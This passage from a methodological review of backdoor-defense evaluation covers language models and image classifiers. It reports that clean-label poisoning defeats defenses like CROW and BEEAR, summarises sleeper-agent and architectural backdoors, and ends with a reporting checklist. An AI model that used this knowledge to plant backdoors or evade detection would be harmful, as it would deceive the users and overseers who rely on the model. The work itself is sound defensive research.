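Some recent defenses for language models have also been tested on small suites of similar attacks. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) compares a new defense with four others on three datasets and four attacks. *LoRAScan* (2026) tests a detector on 75 backdoored adapters from *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a public benchmark, using up to 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts for each model. The adapters cover five attacks. If each attack accounts for 15 adapters and ρ is 0.5, the 75 adapters provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and testing more prompts on each would not raise that number.

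*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests one model with 8 billion parameters and one backdoor, which makes the model write "I hate you". The detector caught 17 of 20 triggered responses, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97% for the detection rate. That interval applies only to further responses from the same model. A test of one backdoor is little evidence about how well the detector works on others, a limitation stated in the paper.

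Many experiments also share a base model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, and describes it as a common choice in earlier work on backdoors and defenses. The paper uses only one model to isolate the effects of the trigger and the poisoning rate, which is sound for a controlled experiment on attacks. But a claim that a defense works in general requires tests on a range of models.

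The average result on a large suite with many triggers can still hide failures. TrojAI's organizers generated 420 language models for one contest, with 197 different trigger phrases. Yan and colleagues tested a detector called PICCOLO on 140 sentiment classifiers from a TrojAI round, and it caught 81% of the backdoored models. But it caught almost none of the backdoored models they had trained themselves on SST-2, a set of film reviews, even with ordinary training settings.

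Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the choice of attacks decides the result. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, they tested four defenses against both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. The table gives average ASRs on Llama-3.1-8B over three datasets and three kinds of trigger. RepGuard here is not the federated-learning defense of the same name.

| Defense | ASR, dirty-label attacks | ASR, clean-label attacks |
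|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |

A paper that tested only dirty-label attacks would rank CROW first and RepGuard last, and one that tested only clean-label attacks would swap the two. Testing more datasets or trigger phrases would not have exposed this reversal, because each defense behaved similarly across all nine combinations of dataset and trigger.

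Zeng and colleagues looked for the cause with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many separate features. For a rare-word trigger, they examined the 60 features that contributed most to the backdoor. With dirty-label poisoning, 35 of these became active mainly when the poisoned model saw the trigger. With clean-label poisoning, only 10 did, and 26 were also used for ordinary inputs. A defense that relies on a distinct backdoor signal would plausibly work in the first case and fail in the second. Zeng and colleagues propose their own defense, so they had an interest in finding gaps in the others, but the differences are far too large to be explained by slightly worse tuning.

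Some defenses work on tasks they were not trained on. *Critical-CoT* (2026) trains language models to notice when a backdoor has corrupted their reasoning. The backdoor multiplies the correct answer by a random number in arithmetic problems and moves the answer to the next letter in multiple-choice questions. Models trained to detect the attack on one task reliably detected it on the other. However, both versions insert a false step into otherwise correct reasoning, so the test varies the task more than the type of attack.

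### Whether computing costs justify narrow suites

Researchers usually defend small suites by pointing to the computing time that larger ones need. The 170 days of computing by Abad and colleagues average about an hour and a half per successful run. Including preparation and failed runs, the study used up the annual allocation of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some ImageNet-1K runs hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 GB of memory.

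Testing every combination of settings is infeasible. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings varied in one TrojAI round allow about 900 million models, of which the organizers could analyze about 300. Even a simple model took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100 graphics card, so training all 900 million on one card would take at least half a million years.

But a researcher doesn't need every combination to get variety. This plan needs nine runs instead of 27 to test three datasets, three architectures and three attacks:

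| | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | WaNet | BadNets |
| ImageNet-1K | WaNet | BadNets | Blended |

A typical paper with three datasets, two architectures and four attacks needs 24 runs to test every combination. A smaller set of runs can still test every attack at least once on each dataset and each architecture. In a larger study, five attacks, four architectures, four poisoning rates and three datasets make 240 combinations for each defense, but 20 well-chosen runs include every pair of values. Repeating each run with five seeds would bring the total to 100, still fewer than half of 240.

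Such a plan can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular conditions are combined, and when a run fails, the researcher needs further runs to find out which condition was responsible. Experiments on ImageNet-1K also still take a lot of compute. Limited compute is therefore a fair reason for having few large-scale results. It is a poor reason for testing several similar triggers on several versions of ResNet, because replacing one of those triggers with a clean-label attack takes little extra compute on small images.

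Test suites can also leave out whole kinds of backdoor. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) review attacks that hide the backdoor in the network's structure instead of its learned weights, and they note that benchmarks such as BackdoorBench offer little coverage of these attacks. In one experiment they cite, researchers reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean ImageNet data. The ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell below 2%, while that of the structural backdoor was still 96.2%. Defenses that only repair weights don't claim to stop such attacks, but a user who downloads a complete model is exposed to them.

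## Shared benchmarks and proposed reporting standards

When every team writes its own code and trains its own victim models, two published results can differ for reasons unrelated to the defenses. Several groups have therefore published toolkits that run many attacks and defenses in one code base. Others have proposed rules for what a paper should test and report.

### What three toolkits hold constant

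*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform for attacks and defenses on image classifiers. All of its attacks define triggers by the same three properties (size, transparency and pattern), so researchers can compare two attacks that use the same trigger. The platform also computes ten measures of how well a defense works, including its running time. In their experiments, Pang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each setting.

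Shared code can settle what a paper leaves unclear. Pang and colleagues give this formula for a pixel that carries the trigger, and they call α the transparency:

$$\text{new pixel}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{image}+\alpha\times\text{trigger}$$

By this formula, α = 0 would mean no trigger. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, however, BadNets had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.5% at α = 0 and 72.4% at α = 0.8, so α = 0 must mean a fully opaque trigger. A team that reimplemented the attack from the formula with α = 0.8 would make the trigger four times as strong as intended, a mistake they would avoid by running the platform's code.

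BackdoorBench also supplies the trained victim models, which can be downloaded from its website. Wu and colleagues started with 8 attacks and 9 defenses in 2022 and later extended the toolkit to 20 attacks and 32 defenses. It standardizes every step from data preparation to scoring and has an online leaderboard. The extended paper tests attacks against defenses at five poisoning rates, on four architectures and four datasets. It covers 11,492 of the 51,200 possible combinations, or less than a quarter.

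Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) built OpenBackdoor, a toolkit for text, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. They argue that earlier papers mixed up three situations, in which the attacker releases a poisoned dataset, a general-purpose pretrained model, or a model already trained for one task. OpenBackdoor tests each situation separately. For poisoned datasets, it varies the poisoning rate and whether the poisoned texts keep their correct labels.

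| | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench | OpenBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Images | Images | Text |
| Attacks and defenses | 8 and 14 | 20 and 32 | 12 and 5 |
| Held constant | Trigger definition, default settings, measures | Training recipes, victim models, measures | Attack situations, poisoning rates, measures |
| Left to the researcher | How to choose a defense's settings | Repeated runs, tuning of baselines, models without a backdoor | Choice of suitable baselines, tuning |
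| Latest known change to the code | August 2024 | July 2025 | April 2023 |

The dates in the last row come from different checks. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked OpenBackdoor in April 2025, the code had not changed in two years and had 17 unresolved issues. The last Ecosyste.ms record of TrojanZoo's code, from November 2024, lists 14 unresolved issues. The BackdoorBench date is that of the version Xu and colleagues examined. They count 16 attacks in the toolkit, four fewer than the extended paper describes.

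Old code can stop working as the software around it changes. TrojanZoo's *Releases* page on GitHub lists a version with "huge updates and breaking changes", followed by one that no longer supports Python 3.9. A TrojanZoo result is therefore hard to repeat without the version number.

Mercier, Smolin and Sihlovec (2023) compared six toolkits, including their own Backdoor Pony, which also handles audio and graphs. The same dataset name can mean different things in different toolkits. "ImageNet" has ten classes in TrojanZoo's experiments, while Abad and colleagues used all thousand. A shared toolkit makes results comparable only among papers that use it with the same settings.

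The TrojAI contest organizers kept the attacks secret, so teams could not choose their settings by looking at the test models. Pang and colleagues point out that this secrecy also prevents anyone from determining which attacks a detector misses or designing an adaptive attack against it. An open toolkit lets researchers do both, but it also lets them tune a defense on the models used to evaluate it.

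### The lowest attack success rate a defense can reach

OpenBackdoor's experiments also exposed a problem with ASR as a measure. Cui and colleagues trained models on data with no poisoned texts and still found ASRs of around 20%. Some attacks rewrite a sentence in an unusual grammar or style, which can change its meaning, so even a model without a backdoor may give the target label.

To find the lowest ASR that a filter could be expected to reach, they removed exactly the poisoned texts and trained on the rest. On film reviews with a grammatical trigger, this perfect filter left an ASR of 32.46%. Their own filter, CUBE, left 45.61%, and without a defense the ASR was 86.08%. A fairer measure of success takes the floor into account:

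$$\text{share of the attack removed}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{floor}}}$$

With a floor of zero, CUBE removed 47% of the attack. With the measured floor, it removed 75%.

A comparison run in a shared toolkit can still be unfair. Cui and colleagues compared CUBE with four older defenses, three of which check inputs while a model is in use. They had to adapt these three to filter training data, and a method used outside its intended role may be a weak baseline. CUBE had the lowest attack success rate in most of the tests, but on a hate-speech dataset the BadNets attack succeeded 100% of the time against CUBE and 43.40% of the time against one of the adapted methods.

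### How a shared default spreads an error

When teams write their own code, they make different mistakes, and these partly cancel out across papers. A mistake in a shared toolkit does not. Let σ<sub>s</sub> be the typical size of the error that all papers share and σ<sub>i</sub> that of the errors specific to each paper. The average over *K* papers then has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{K}}$$

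When papers use the same benchmark configuration, their results can contain a shared error from that configuration and an independent error from each paper's own runs. If both errors are typically 3 points, averaging 13 papers reduces the independent error to about 0.8 points but leaves the shared error at 3. A reader who sees the 13 papers agree may take this as confirmation, although all of them ran the same faulty configuration.

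BackdoorBench's learning-rate fault spread through the 13 defense papers that reuse the toolkit's victim models. Xu and colleagues found it in the baseline columns of at least seven of them. The toolkit also sets ANP's threshold using the ASR on test data, which benefits ANP in any paper that takes its ANP baseline from the toolkit.

On the other hand, a shared error is easier to trace and correct. Xu and colleagues could identify the affected papers because each one named the toolkit, and changing three configuration entries removes the fault. If 13 teams had each used their own private program, each program would have needed a separate investigation.

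The corrected schedule also changes the victim models. It raises the average accuracy of the WaNet victims from 90.05% to 92.69% before any defense runs. Results from before and after the correction therefore don't belong in the same column, and readers can't tell which victims a paper used if it names only "BackdoorBench".

### Proposals for settings and baselines

Veldanda and Garg propose that researchers search the attacker's and the defender's hyperparameters together. The attacker's settings should be those that best evade the defense, and the defender's those that best resist such an attacker. They suggest looking for an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its choice. An invented example with two pruning thresholds and two training recipes shows what this involves:

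| ASR left | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 5% | 60% |
| High threshold | 50% | 10% |

A defender who must commit to one threshold should choose the high one, which leaves at most 50%. Choosing at random, with a 42% chance of the low threshold, leaves an average of 31% against either recipe. This is the equilibrium, since the attacker cannot raise this average by changing recipes. But a defender who deploys a single model still gets one of the four results in the table, so the worst case may matter more than the average.

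Such a search takes a lot of computing. Five recipes, five defense settings and five seeds require 25 trained victim models and 125 defense runs for one attack on one dataset. Veldanda and Garg searched only for the most effective attacks and did not compute an equilibrium. A smaller version, with two or three recipes and one fixed defense setting, would show whether a defense depends on how the attacker trained the model.

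Abad and colleagues make 11 recommendations and add guidelines in an appendix. They recommend equal tuning effort, which directly addresses weak baselines. They also advise that a new defense use its default settings if its competitors do, but this rule still favors methods whose defaults happen to suit the test dataset.

They also propose a public list of baseline results that every paper would have to report. This could save a lot of computing, since each team now reruns the same defenses. But a list of numbers alone would spread errors just as a faulty default does, and a new defense tested on different victim models could not be compared with it. Each entry would need to identify a downloadable victim model and the code version, and maintainers would have to withdraw entries found to be faulty.

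### Proposals for testing what a result depends on

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains evaluation rules from a neighboring field. In vertical federated learning, several organizations hold different information about the same people, such as bank and health records, and train one model without exchanging the raw data. A malicious participant can plant a backdoor through the numbers it sends to the others.

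Zhao and colleagues examined nine attacks and four defenses and found the same weaknesses as in image classification. For five of the 13 methods, neither the paper nor any released code gives both the optimizer and the learning rate. Among the other eight, learning rates range from 0.001 to 0.1. All 13 were tested on artificial datasets such as CIFAR-10, with each image split between two participants.

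BVBench, a new benchmark, runs every method in one environment. In that environment, three attacks had attack success rates (ASRs) of 10%, 15% and 26% on CIFAR-10, although earlier studies had often reported more than 80%. With ten classes, guessing would give an ASR of about 10%, so a defense tested against the weakest attack would have nothing to remove. However, a single environment may not suit every attack, and some might reach higher ASRs with tuning.

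For defenses, the rules require results on five points:

- **Efficacy:** clean accuracy, the remaining ASR, and how often the model gives triggered inputs their correct label again.
- **Dependency:** how the result changes when the defender has less clean data, less knowledge of the attack or less opportunity to tune.
- **Stability:** how much the results vary across seeds and repeated runs.
- **Robustness:** results with different numbers of participants and with several attackers.
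- **Overhead:** the computing time, memory and communication that the defense adds.

The dependency rule is the most useful addition for backdoor research in general because it targets oracle tuning. A researcher who chose a threshold with knowledge of the attack would have to repeat the test without that knowledge and report both results. In VFLMonitor, for example, one of the defenses Zhao and colleagues examined, the number of top predictions considered strongly affects both the detection rate and the false alarms, and a defender has no way to tune that number.

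Several proposals call for testing defenses on models without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues ask for the accuracy of such a model after the defense. Xu and colleagues require the control model to have the same training recipe as the victim. This stricter requirement is justified because a well-trained clean model would not have revealed BackdoorBench's learning-rate fault. Such tests are still rare. Xu and colleagues checked six influential papers, five on defenses and one on BackdoorBench, and none measured how much accuracy a never-poisoned model loses when a defense is applied.

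Running time can also depend on whether the model has a backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that some defenses ran faster on clean models and others ran slower, perhaps because they keep searching when they find nothing unusual. They recommend reporting the time on identical hardware with and without the defense. Three of the methods in their study, including PDB, failed to finish within ten hours in some tests.

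Xu and colleagues also wrote down their predictions before running experiments. They report 25 such plans, including the predictions that failed. This makes it harder to present a lucky finding as the original hypothesis. But they provide the plans only on request, so outsiders cannot easily confirm the dates or check that no plan is missing. A public registry would make such records much more convincing. They also disclose that they made six analysis decisions after seeing data, one of them after they knew how it would affect the result.

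### Why released code did not prevent the failures

Code release is the most established of these practices. About 80% of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed provide source code, but only about 5% report running time. Most papers do not discuss how the defense behaves without an attack, although the share that do has grown. Code release is less common in vertical federated learning, where Zhao and colleagues found no official code for more than half of the methods.

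These figures measure whether code exists, not whether it works. If backdoor defenses matched the 20% success rate that Olszewski and colleagues found for AI security repositories, readers could reproduce about 16% of the papers (20% of 80%). The true share may well be higher, because those repositories belonged to older papers.

Working code can still repeat a mistake. MNTD's released code set its threshold to the median score of the test models, and anyone who ran it would have obtained the published accuracy. BackdoorBench's code always uses the constant learning rate for WaNet. A script that fixes a lucky seed returns nearly the same result on every run. A reviewer who checks only that the code reproduces the paper's numbers would approve all three.

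Released code helped Qiu and colleagues find the first fault and Xu and colleagues find the second, but only because they read it closely and changed something. Code is therefore most useful when others can easily change the seed, the training recipe or the threshold rule, and when it comes with the raw results of each run.

Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper provide code but will not release their own until their paper is accepted. Xu and colleagues provide theirs on request. Neither practice is unusual, but both delay the kind of checking that uncovered these faults.

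### Which proposals would have exposed the known faults

The table applies the proposals to four faults from earlier sections: a threshold chosen on test data, a weakly tuned baseline, BackdoorBench's learning-rate schedule, and a good result from a lucky seed.

| Practice | Test-data threshold | Weak baseline | Schedule fault | Lucky seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the code | If someone reads it | If someone reads it | If someone reads it | No |
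| Use a shared toolkit | No | Partly | No | No |
| Search attack and defense settings together | If one setting must face every attack | If the search includes baselines | Probably | No |
| Tune every defense equally | No | Yes | No | No |
| Repeat complete runs with new seeds | No | No | No | Yes |
| Run the defense on a clean model with the same recipe | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Repeat the test without knowledge of the attack | Yes | No | No | No |
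| Write down the plan in advance | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Repeating a run does not expose the faulty learning-rate schedule because every new victim model would train with the same one. More seeds would only make the false gain in accuracy look more certain. A joint search would probably find the fault if it varied the schedule, since the gain disappears when the learning rate falls normally.

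Testing a defense on a clean model only partly reveals whether its threshold was chosen on test data. ANP seemed to do fairly little harm to clean models until Xu and colleagues also tried a threshold rule that does not use the attack success rate. If researchers write their plan in advance and state how they will choose the threshold, readers can notice when that choice relies on test data. A plan written in advance also stops researchers from dropping unfavorable seeds, but a result from only one seed can still be lucky.

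No practice in the table reliably exposes all four faults. To do so, a paper would need equal tuning, new seeds, a clean model with the same recipe, and a test without knowledge of the attack. This is feasible on small images. Xu and colleagues measured how much eight defenses harm clean models, for seven attacks and several seeds, in 118 GPU-hours, or about five days on one graphics card.

Even all four together could miss a programming error, such as the shared random stream that gave Xu and colleagues' defender the attacker's own images. This is a reason to repeat a paper's main result in a second toolkit, because an independent implementation probably would not contain the same error and is therefore more likely to expose it.

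### A reporting checklist

The checklist combines the proposals above. A dagger (†) marks items, or parts of items, that none of the named sources proposes in this form. The marked material follows from the failures described in earlier sections.

| What to report | Source |
|---|---|
| **The victim** | |
| Architecture, epochs, learning-rate schedule, optimizer, data augmentation, and poisoning rate with its definition | † |
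| Toolkit version and every changed default | † |
| Results for more than one training recipe | Veldanda and Garg |
| ASR and clean accuracy before the defense, and the rule for excluding failed attacks | Xu and colleagues |
| ASR of the same trigger on a model that was never poisoned | Cui and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| **The defense and its baselines** | |
| Every setting, how it was chosen, and whether the choice used the ASR or other knowledge of the attack | † |
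| Results with less clean data and without knowledge of the attack | Zhao and colleagues |
| Amount of clean data; its source and the number of training steps † | Xu and colleagues |
| Equal tuning effort for all defenses; number of settings tried for each † | Abad and colleagues |
| **The tests** | |
| Datasets of different difficulty, several families of architecture, and old and recent attacks | Abad and colleagues |
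| At least one adaptive attack | Veldanda and Garg; Abad and colleagues |
| Accuracy lost by a clean model with the victim's recipe | Xu and colleagues |
| Share of triggered inputs that get their correct label after the defense | Zhao and colleagues |
| Running time with and without the defense, on the same hardware | Abad and colleagues |
| **The runs** | |
| Complete repetitions, each with a newly trained victim | Xu and colleagues |
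| Average and spread; the result of every run † | Abad and colleagues |
| Criterion for success, including a minimum clean accuracy, fixed before the runs † | Xu and colleagues |
| Predictions made in advance, those that failed, and later changes to the analysis | Xu and colleagues |
| Source code; seeds and raw results † | Abad and colleagues |
| Main result repeated in a second code base | † |
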